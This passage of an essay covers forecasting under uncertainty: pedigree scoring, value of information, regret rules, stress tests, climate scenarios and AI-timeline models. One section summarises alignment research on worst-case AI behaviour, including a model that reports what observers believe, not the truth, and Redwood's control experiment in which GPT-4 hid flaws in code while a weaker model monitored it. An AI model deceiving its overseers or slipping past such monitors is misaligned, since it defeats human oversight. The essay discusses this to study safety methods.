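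Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz devised a system called NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree) to record this difference. The pedigree is a set of scores for how people arrived at the number. Typically, experts rate each input from 0 to 4 on several criteria, such as how directly the data measures the quantity, how much data there is, how sound the method was, and whether anyone has checked the result independently.

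In the example, D might score 3 for the amount of data, because METR has tested many AI systems on more than two hundred tasks. The number of doublings, n, might score only 1, because deciding what time horizon a job requires is largely guesswork. An analyst can plot each input's pedigree against its effect on the output to find inputs that have a large effect and weak evidence. With the narrower range for D, n is the obvious input to research. Even with the wider range for D, n deserves attention, because its own range is based on guesswork and could easily be too narrow.

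Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, applied NUSAP in four case studies. They concluded that it works for both complex models and simple calculations, and for a model's assumptions as well as its parameters. The last point is useful because an assumption such as steady growth can have a pedigree even if the formula contains no number for it. But Funtowicz and Ravetz were among the authors, the scores are opinions, and the case studies show that people can use the method, not that it improves their forecasts.

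### What is it worth to know a parameter?

To find out whether a parameter is key, we can ask how much better off the decision-maker would expect to be if they learned its true value before deciding. A variance index can't show this, because it doesn't take any decision into account.

A heat pump would cost the household £6,000 more than a boiler, so it has to save more than £400 a year to recover the extra cost over fifteen years. Suppose the household thinks savings of £300 and £600 a year are equally likely.

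| Annual saving | Gain from choosing the heat pump |
|---|---|
| £300 | −£1,500 |
| £600 | £3,000 |
| Average | £750 |

With no further information, the household should buy the heat pump and expect to gain £750. Suppose a surveyor could tell them the true saving before they decide. Half the time the answer would be £600, and they would buy the heat pump and gain £3,000. The other half of the time it would be £300, and they would buy the boiler and neither gain nor lose. On average they would gain £1,500, which is £750 more than without the survey, so they should pay at most £750 for it. Jackson and colleagues call this £750 the expected value of partial perfect information, "partial" because the household learns only one parameter.

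If the two possible savings were £420 and £900, the range would be wider but the survey would be worth nothing, because the heat pump would be the better choice either way. Similarly, servicing the heat pump might cost £20 more or £20 less a year than expected. Over fifteen years, that would raise or lower the average gain of £750 by £300. The gain stays positive, so it isn't worth paying to find out about servicing alone.

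Real surveys are also sometimes wrong. If the surveyor is right only 80% of the time, a report of a £600 saving means an 80% chance of gaining £3,000 and a 20% chance of losing £1,500, which averages to a gain of £2,100. After a report of a £300 saving, the household would lose £600 on average with the heat pump, so it would buy the boiler and gain nothing. The two reports are equally likely, so the household gains £1,050 on average, which makes the survey worth £300 instead of £750.

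*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists three conditions for a parameter to be worth learning about: it must be uncertain, it must affect the benefits of the options, and the choice between them must be in doubt. In the stroke model, halving pollution from transport would prevent about 375 strokes a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 800. Jackson and colleagues suppose that the policy is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 500, so on current evidence the government should reject it. Further research is worth paying for only because the true number might be above 500.

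Sometimes a forecaster wants an accurate estimate but has no decision in mind. Jackson and colleagues show that if the loss from an error is proportional to its square, the value of learning a parameter is the expected reduction in variance. For D in the original example, the expected reduction is 65.3 out of a total variance of 100.4, and dividing the first number by the second gives the first-order index again.

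Value-of-information calculations use the same model and assumed probabilities as the forecast, so they omit any possibility that the forecast omits. A household that was certain of saving £600 would calculate that a survey was worthless, even if the true figure was £300.

If the evidence doesn't exist yet, the decision-maker also has to consider what they might lose by waiting for it. The household could watch how much a neighbour's new heat pump saves over a winter, but its own old boiler might break down in January.

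## What do worst cases and scenarios add?

The household could put a value on the survey only because it had probabilities for the possible savings. For many key parameters, nobody can defend a probability. There may be no record of similar cases, or experts may disagree so widely that an average of their answers means little. People then often plan for a worst case or compare their options across several scenarios. Somebody still has to choose the values, and people have chosen some that were too optimistic and others that were too pessimistic.

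### Choosing without a probability

Suppose a riverside town has to protect itself from floods for the next forty years. Plan A is to build a wall now, which costs £10 million whatever happens. Plan B is to patch the existing bank, which costs £2 million if the river's peak flows stay about the same, but £30 million, including flood damage, if they rise a lot. Hydrologists disagree about how likely a large rise is.

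A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the plan that would have been best in the circumstances.

| £ million | Cost if flows stay the same | Cost if flows rise | Regret if flows stay the same | Regret if flows rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Plan B | 2 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951, picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. That is plan A, because its regret can't exceed £8 million and plan B's could reach £20 million.

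Someone who minimizes expected cost needs a probability. If p is the chance that flows rise, plan B costs 2 + 28p on average. Plan B is the better choice when this is less than 10, which means p is below 8/28, or about 29%.

The case for minimizing expected cost is that the likelihood of a bad outcome matters. If the chance of a large rise were 5%, plan B would cost £3.4 million on average, and a town that built the wall would be paying £6.6 million extra for its security. A town that followed minimax regret would build the wall even if the chance were one in a million. Also, a government that makes hundreds of unrelated decisions will almost certainly spend least in total if it minimizes the expected cost of each. This second argument is weaker when the decisions share a parameter. If a hundred towns rely on the same estimate of river flow, an error in that estimate will affect them all.

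The case for minimax regret is that it lets the town choose a plan even when the experts can't settle on a probability. If their estimates range from 10% to 60%, expected cost favours plan B at 10% and plan A at 60%, so picking a number in between amounts to picking the plan. Minimax regret also ensures that the town is never more than £8 million worse off than it could have been, which may matter a great deal to a small town that a £30 million bill would bankrupt. A supporter of expected cost would reply that the calculation can include the harm of bankruptcy. If the town considers the £30 million bill as bad as one of £60 million, the threshold for choosing plan A falls from 29% to 14%.

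Under minimax regret, an option that the town rejects can also change its choice between the other two, which it shouldn't. Suppose the wall costs £25 million instead of £10 million. Its largest regret is then £23 million and plan B's is £5 million, so the town would choose plan B. Now an engineer proposes plan C, a hydroelectric dam whose income depends on high flows, so that it costs £3 million overall if flows rise and £60 million if they don't. Plan C's largest regret is £58 million, so the town would reject it. But because the dam would be so cheap if flows rose, adding it to the options raises plan B's largest regret to £27 million, above the wall's, and the town would choose the wall instead.

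A simpler rule is to pick the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. It doesn't have this problem here, because it leads to the £25 million wall with or without the dam. The wall would save the town £5 million if flows rise, but the rule doesn't count the £23 million that plan B would save if they don't.

Often the town won't have to choose between rules. With the original costs, it only needs to know whether the probability of a large rise is above or below 29%, which is a switching value like those the Treasury requires. If the hydrologists' estimates range from 1% to 20%, plan B has the lower expected cost under all of them, even though the highest estimate is twenty times the lowest. The choice of rule matters only when the range of plausible probabilities includes the switching value.

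### A worst case that was too mild

A stress test calculates whether an institution could survive a chosen set of bad conditions. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy or guarantee American mortgages, were two of the largest institutions ever to undergo one. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion in mortgages.

A 1992 law created a regulator for the two companies and told it to design a test of whether they could survive ten years of severe stress. The regulator based its worst case on actual losses on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The test took effect in 2002. Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that if the companies met the test's standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". On their reported figures, both companies passed easily in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September the government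 declared them insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. One problem was the scenario, which assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, when they actually fell by 18%. It also assumed that prices would rise for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default.

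The other problem was the parameters that converted house prices into defaults. The regulator had estimated them from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them. Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual house prices and interest rates, so that any remaining error came from the model itself. For the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, but about 2% did. In the old data, people who had borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60%. In the newer data, this ratio had reached 16 by the end of 2008.

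Re-estimating the parameters every quarter would have roughly halved the errors after 2006. If the regulator had also added variables such as borrowers' credit scores, its own mild scenario would have revealed a shortage of capital a year before the collapse. With the actual fall in house prices, the shortage would have appeared at the end of 2006.

Some of this is hindsight, because nobody in 2006 could have put the actual fall in house prices into a test. But the regulator could have re-estimated the parameters without foresight. The law may have discouraged it by requiring it to publish the whole model, which meant a lot of administrative work for even a small revision. The test also ignored the companies' future loans, and those made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage.

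Frame and colleagues don't think a stress test is bad just because reality turns out worse. A regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that any company that passed would never fail, but holding that much capital might cost more than the extra stability was worth. The outdated parameters are harder to excuse. The test used worst-case house prices and interest rates, but the link from house prices to defaults still reflected an earlier, safer mortgage market, so the test underestimated losses even though it looked severe. People who rely on a worst case therefore need to know which of its parameters are unfavourable and which are ordinary.

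### A worst case mistaken for a forecast

People made the opposite mistake with the emissions pathway RCP8.5. It describes greenhouse gas emissions high enough to trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Researchers at IIASA built it with a later version of the MESSAGE model, and it became one of four standard pathways for climate models in 2011. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* (2026), it was meant to be a very high baseline, with nearly 5 °C of warming since pre-industrial times. But many studies called it "business as usual", so readers took it for the expected path.

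In 2020 the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this label in a comment in *Nature*. RCP8.5 required the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, and they saw no sign of this happening. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3 °C of warming. They accepted using RCP8.5 to study extreme risks, as long as nobody presented it as the likely outcome. The climatologist Michael Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that the 3 °C estimate left out carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming releases more carbon.

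Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the pathway on different grounds. The world's total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. They also argued that it was the best match for current and stated policies up to 2050, which is as far ahead as many decision-makers plan. They said that choosing a lower pathway would mean assuming emissions cuts that hadn't happened.

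A close match over fifteen years is weak evidence about 2100. If emissions grow by 2% a year on one path and 1% on another, cumulative emissions differ by only about 7% after fifteen years, but after 95 years annual emissions are two and a half times as high on the first path. Two lower pathways from the next generation also matched recent emissions better than the successor to RCP8.5 did. The argument about 2050 is more persuasive, because a city replacing its drains may not need projections for 2100. But it only justifies using RCP8.5 up to 2050, and the alarming results that people called business as usual were mostly for the end of the century.

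In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven new scenarios that replace climate modellers' old pathways. They say that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Their new High scenario assumes that governments abandon climate policies, and its emissions are meant to be as high as is plausible. They state that it isn't business as usual, and that even their Medium scenario, which continues the policies of 2025, shouldn't be read as the most likely outcome.

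Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| | Old scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest warming in 2100 | 1.5 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Highest warming in 2100 | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C |
| CO₂ emitted from 2024 to 2100 in the highest scenario | about 7,600 billion tonnes | about 3,820 billion tonnes |

The path under today's policies is about 1.7 °C cooler than SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7 °C of that difference to real progress, and the rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never likely. Donald Trump wrote that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026). Both he and the people who had called the scenario business as usual treated a worst case as a forecast.

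The lowest of the old scenarios erred in the other direction, by being too optimistic. It had emissions falling fast from 2020, which didn't happen. In its replacement, warming peaks at about 1.8 °C in the middle of the century and then falls.

Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities, because estimating them requires subjective judgements that climate researchers don't widely share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so they still had to judge which likelihoods were negligible. By contrast, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* used a set of probabilistic projections and found that emissions in 2100 had a well below 1% chance of exceeding those in SSP5-8.5.

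The High scenario's 3.3 °C is the middle estimate of warming for its emissions, not the worst case. Hausfather gives a 5–95% range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C, and WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* says that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. A planner who took 3.3 °C as the worst case would repeat the mortgage regulator's mistake by combining a bad value for one parameter (emissions) with an ordinary value for another (how strongly the climate responds).

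### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

The regulator and the climate modellers chose their scenarios before anyone tested a plan against them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed a method called robust decision making, which finds scenarios by testing a plan first. The analyst tests the plan on a very large number of combinations of values, then looks for what the failures have in common. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), by Benjamin Bryant and Lempert, describes this last step, called scenario discovery.

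The town could use it to test plan B. Its engineers build a model with several uncertain parameters, such as how much peak flows will rise (from 0% to 40%) and how long a wall would take to build if the town ordered one later (from 3 to 12 years). They count the plan as a failure if it costs more than £10 million, because building the wall now would then have been the better choice. They run the model 1,000 times with values spread evenly across these ranges, and the plan fails in 240 of the runs.

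A computer then searches for the region where the failures are concentrated. It starts with all 1,000 runs and tries cutting off a thin slice along each parameter in turn, such as the runs with the smallest rise in flow. It makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures, and repeats this until it has a small region that people can describe in a sentence. Suppose the final region contains the 250 runs in which flows rise by more than 25% and a wall takes more than six years to build, and the plan fails in 200 of them. The region's coverage, the share of all failures that it contains, is 200/240, or 83%. Its density, the share of its runs that fail, is 200/250, or 80%. A smaller region usually has higher density but lower coverage, so the analyst has to compromise between the two.

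The council now has a scenario it can use, in which plan B does badly because the river rises a lot and the town can't build quickly. It can't do much about the river, but it can buy the land and get planning permission now, so that a wall would take four years to build, and then run the model again with the improved plan. It can also decide in advance which warning signs would make it start building.

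Lempert and David Groves applied this approach to the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan became expensive mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced water imports more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. When the agency could adapt the plan as conditions changed, 72% of the expensive outcomes disappeared, and the best of the revised plans removed more than 80%.

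This partly solves the problem of the missing probability. The town no longer needs a probability for every value of every parameter, only a rough idea of whether the failure region is likely enough to matter. But the density of 80% is a share of runs, not the chance of failure, and the engineers spread those runs evenly because they didn't know which values were likely. If the council picks whichever plan fails in the fewest runs, it is making a strong assumption, perhaps without realizing it, that all 1,000 are equally likely.

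Like any sensitivity analysis, the method can't reveal a failure that lies outside the analyst's ranges or is caused by something missing from the model. But it would probably have exposed the weakness in the IIASA forecast, because analysts who ran the model a thousand times with different costs would easily have noticed the runs without nuclear power.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Scenarios usually come as stories, and people tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail. But added detail can't make a story more probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to come true. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance of happening.

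In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters. They asked some for the probability that the USA and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14% and the second group's 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the second event can't happen without the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, so the combination is easier to imagine.

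Detail can still be useful. Someone who hadn't thought about Poland might reasonably raise their estimate of a break in relations after hearing about it, as long as their estimate for a break from any cause is at least as high as their estimate for one involving Poland. Writing out a scenario in full also shows whether its parts fit together, which is hard to tell from a single number. The stories in a set of scenarios are best read as examples. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that many different developments could produce similar emissions, and their modellers reached high emissions both through rapid fossil-fuelled growth and through a world of hostile, competing regions. They chose the second story for the High scenario, but high emissions are more probable than that story because they could also come about in other ways.

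The same goes for *AI 2027*, which accompanies its numerical model with a detailed story. Readers who find one of its political episodes absurd have learned very little about how fast AI will progress, and they shouldn't become more confident in its dates because the story is gripping.

### Official scenarios for AI

Several governments and international bodies now use scenarios to think about AI. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four for the OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on policy. The scenarios range from AI progress stalling to accelerating. The researchers based them on recent trends, expert opinion and the OECD's trial indicators of what AI can do, and intend them as a baseline for studying AI's effects.

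According to the OECD, this work also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the international assessment of AI risks that Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to the report, by 2030 progress could plausibly have slowed or reached a plateau, continued at its recent rate, or sped up dramatically, for example because AI systems were accelerating AI research.

Britain has its own set of five scenarios, which range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to a take-off with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). *AI Scenarios 2030*, by GO-Science, the government's science office, says that they are not predictions and that the future may combine elements of all five. The office wants every department to use them as a shared baseline. Its earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*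 said the purpose was to find a course of action that can withstand a range of futures, which is close to Lempert's aim.

A government might want inspectors to spend nine months checking each new AI system before its release. The inspectors can keep up if a company produces one major system a year, but if progress accelerates and a new one arrives every four months, they will fall further behind with each system. Either the company will then wait for years or the government will give up on the checks. Officials can see this without agreeing on how likely the faster scenario is. They might then pay for quicker inspections, which would be useful in either scenario, instead of arguing about which one to believe.

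This is the same reasoning as in robust decision making, but with four or five futures instead of thousands. A small set is much easier to discuss in a meeting, and nobody has a trustworthy model of AI's effects on society to run a thousand times. The disadvantage is that a policy might work in every scenario in the set and fail in a combination that nobody wrote down. It also matters how the scenarios were chosen. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses morphological analysis to build five scenarios for a European think tank. The analyst lists the main uncertain parameters, gives each a few possible values, and selects combinations that are consistent. Readers can then at least see which combinations were left out.

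Readers may also supply the missing probabilities themselves. Given four scenarios, some will assume that each has a 25% chance, and others will treat one in the middle as the forecast. Scenario developers can warn against this, but as RCP8.5 showed, they have little control over how people use a scenario after publication.

### Assuming the worst in alignment research

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A key question about any alignment method is how likely it is to produce a system that behaves well in tests but works against its developers once they rely on it. Nobody has a defensible estimate of that likelihood for very capable systems, so some researchers assume the worst case.

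*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a way it could fail. The failure has to be possible but doesn't have to be likely. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners can see the diamond only through a camera. A thief could steal it and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The builder suggests training the system to answer questions truthfully, using cases in which people know the right answer. The breaker replies that training might instead produce a system that says whatever a person watching the camera would believe. That system would answer every training question correctly, but would also report that the diamond was safe when the camera was showing a photograph.

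Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research used the same assumption in an experiment reported in *AI Control* (2023). They assumed that their more capable model, GPT-4, was trying to sabotage its work, and had it hide security flaws in programs. They then measured how well a weaker, trusted model could pick out suspicious programs for people to check. This was effectively a stress test of the safety measures, with the researchers playing the attacker as well as they could.

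One argument for assuming the worst is that failures of this kind may not happen at random. If a building has a hundred doors and one is unlocked, a visitor who tries a door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, but a burglar who tries them all will succeed. An AI system searching for a way around its restrictions would be more like the burglar, so a low average failure rate would be little reassurance. A second argument is that developers usually learn from failures, and a system that behaves well whenever they test it gives them none to learn from. If the first visible failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, they can't rely on correcting their mistakes afterwards. Assuming the worst can also save time, because a breaker can sometimes reject a bad idea in an afternoon, while testing it properly might require a system that doesn't exist yet.

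The main drawback of the worst-case rule is that researchers may reject methods that would probably have worked. Suppose one method has a 90% chance of working and would be ready in a year, and another would work even in the worst case but needs ten years. If companies are going to release dangerous systems in three years whatever happens, only the first can help, but the worst-case rule would favour the second. Safety measures designed for the worst case can also make a system slower and more expensive to use, and a company under pressure from competitors may then drop them.

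A worst case also needs a limit. No method is safe against a system that can do anything, so researchers have to assume that it can't, for example, guess every password or persuade every inspector. These limits are unverified assumptions, and they can be too optimistic about harm, as the assumed 11% fall in house prices was. If researchers instead assume a system so capable that every method fails, the worst case can't help them choose between methods.

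Worst-case results are also easy to misread as forecasts. The Redwood experiment tested whether a safety measure could catch sabotage that the researchers had asked for. It wasn't designed to show how often an AI system would attempt sabotage unprompted, and citing it as evidence of that would repeat the mistake of calling the RCP8.5 emissions scenario business as usual.

Some developers instead spread their efforts across several scenarios. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. It said it didn't know which was true and would look for research that helped in several of them. If safety proves almost impossible, the most useful result might be strong evidence of the danger, so that the world could stop development in time.

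This seems better than planning for one level of difficulty, but the best approach probably also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A worst-case assumption makes sense for the final safeguard on a system that could do enormous, irreversible harm. It makes less sense when people can see and correct a system's mistakes, because insisting on a guarantee would then mostly delay useful improvements.

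## Which parameters decide forecasts of when AI will automate AI research?

An alignment method that takes ten years to develop will be ready in time only if dangerous systems are at least ten years away. Many forecasters think the arrival of such systems depends mainly on when AI can automate AI research, because each better system could then help build the next. They have no record of similar events to extrapolate from, so they rely on models, and in most of these one or two assumed numbers largely determine the forecast date.

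### Anchors from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft of *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford it. To estimate the date, she had to assume how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve, and how much anyone would spend.

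The amount of computation needed was the most uncertain input, and Cotra took its range from biology. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, and evolution needed something like 10⁴¹ to produce that brain. If the amount of computation a company can afford grows tenfold every two years, it takes 34 years to get from the first number to the second. Cotra spread her probability over these two anchors and several between them, and her median date was about 2050.

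Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median to about 2040. One reason was that a dollar bought almost ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. That error covers only one of the seventeen factors of ten between the two anchors. She also lowered the target, because she now thought AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest.

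### A curve that fixed the answer

By 2025 forecasters could base their estimates on METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the human brain. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast as a person and at a thirtieth of the cost.

Lifland and Jurkovic's first method started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extended it to the length they thought a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland put at ten years and Jurkovic at six weeks. Each gave about a 40% probability to steady growth and about 40% to growth in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They then shortened the estimated time to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

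The choice of curve mattered much more than the choice of target. Lifland's target was about eighty times as long as Jurkovic's, which is a little over six doublings. If the doubling time stayed at their initial 4.5 months, those doublings would take about 28 months. On the accelerating curve they would take less than eight months, because they come late, when each doubling is short.

The computational physicist who had got a complex number out of this curve also examined the rest of the model. On the accelerating curve, all the doublings fit into 45 months, so the superhuman coder arrives before the end of 2029 even if the horizon starts at a nanosecond. Somebody reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is sixty billion times too short. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because the other curves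 had to cover the extra distance. The forecasters had sampled most of their parameters from wide distributions but fixed the starting horizon and the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time at single values, so their simulation couldn't show how much the 10% mattered.

The physicist also found that the "steady" curve wasn't steady once the forecasters added the research speedup. The formula for that speedup, when applied to past years, implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%.

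The second method began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, but had to assume its ceiling, which they set a third above the best human's score. When the physicist estimated the ceiling from the data instead, AI had already almost reached it. The simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves rather than the fitted curve, though Lifland said the curve had "informed" those dates.

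Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the physicist had found some real mistakes, and paid a $500 bounty for them. They agreed to correct the description of the model. Lifland dropped an argument for acceleration that in fact counted against it, and accepted that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's output. A newer version of the model treated the 10% as uncertain. Both men still maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and challenged critics to build a better model.

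The challenge is fair because people who have to plan need some estimate. The physicist offered none, and instead drew six curves that arguably fit the data, with the superhuman coder arriving anywhere from within a year to never. But the lack of a better model doesn't make this one informative. The critique showed that the dates came mostly from the forecasters' opinion about the shape of a curve, though not that the dates were wrong. The IIASA results had similarly come from the ceilings on coal and reactors.

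### Thirty-three parameters or eight

The group's AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, describes more of the process. It starts from projections of how much computing power and how many researchers a leading company will have. The modellers multiply computing power by software efficiency, which rises as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, to get "effective compute". As effective compute rises, AI automates more of the coding, research speeds up, and software efficiency rises faster. A later phase adds AI systems with better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to investigate.

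To estimate when the automated coder would arrive, the group had to assume how much effective compute it would require. They worked this out from time horizons, so the estimate again depended on whether each doubling gets easier. In an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, this parameter could move the arrival date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine its value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

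Kwa therefore built a smaller model without time horizons. It has two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = logistic(v × [ln(CS) − ln E])

S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it is rising. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them. The logistic function turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

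The term L/(1 − f) comes from assuming that people work only on the tasks AI can't do and that those tasks are always the bottleneck. If AI can do half the tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining one, so the uplift is 2. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the uplift is 100.

| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
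| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further improvement, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Returns to labour and computing together, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of this, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human researchers, L | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing power, C | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. This is a different milestone from the automated coder, which concerns only coding.

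Kwa tested each input by changing its value while sampling the others from their ranges, which avoids the main weakness of changing one input while holding the rest fixed. 1/v and β mattered most. Suppose, for example, that AI can do half of the tasks today and that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). If 1/v is 1.5, getting from 50% to 99% of tasks takes a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 2.7 years. If 1/v is 4.2, it takes a 240-million-fold increase, or 7.5 years. Kwa's colleague David Rein would start the range for 1/v at 2.1, which alone raises the shortest time to 3.8 years.

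The other input, β, sets how quickly researchers run out of easy improvements. After software efficiency has risen tenfold, keeping it growing at the same rate takes twice as much research if β is 0.3 and ten times as much if β is 1.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. By a wall he means something like the growth of computing power and staff slowing around 2030. In his own model, a later date requires both slow automation and a high β, even though he chose several assumptions to make the date later, such as ruling out full automation. But he used only one growth path for computing power and one for staff, so his sensitivity analysis can't show how much they matter. He built the model in about fifteen hours from what he calls educated guesses, and he doesn't think anyone can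 test it against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Do three methods make the forecast more reliable?

The AI Futures Project now partly agrees with Kwa about time horizons. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it isn't clear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways of estimating the effective compute such a coder requires, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which they prefer.

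They also describe a simple version of the uplift method with three parameters. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one of his values at a time.

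| Change | Months to the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 44 |

The result depends much less on the target than the time-horizon method's result does, which is an improvement. But it depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. The values of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's follow-up trial with developers, which METR considers biased downwards.

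The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these estimates imply that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because one new model was well above the company's usual trend. They argue that staff may exaggerate, but that this affects the trend only if the exaggeration is growing. It may well be growing, because people impressed by a new system could easily overstate its benefits more than they did with the last one. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

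Later answers show how much self-reports could distort the model's forecast. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal system said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Entering 12 as today's uplift in the simple model gives a forecast of four months until the automated coder. Yet METR found that the company's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

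Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates, and they took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. How encouraging it is depends on how independent the methods' errors are. Suppose each method's date is typically off by two years. If the errors are independent, two methods will typically differ by nearly three years, so close agreement would be some evidence that the dates are accurate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, two methods will typically differ by only about 1.3 years, even when both are badly wrong.

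The correlation is probably high, because the three methods estimate the same quantity, the effective compute that an automated coder requires, and share the rest of the model. If computing power grows more slowly than the group expects, all three dates will be too early. The same people also chose the inputs for each method, and Kokotajlo's doubling time for uplift is 5 months partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher. One parameter can move the time-horizon method's answer by two decades, so that method can be made to match almost any date. The forecasters could have done this without intending to, since people tend to recheck an input more often when its result seems strange than when it looks right.

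Kwa's date of 2032 isn't an independent check either, because he adapted the AI Futures Model and took his values partly from other timelines models. It would be better evidence if people who disagree about AI each chose inputs for one method, without seeing the dates from the others. Forecasts also depend heavily on who makes them. With the same model and the same three methods, the three authors' own medians for the automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

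### Does progress feed itself?

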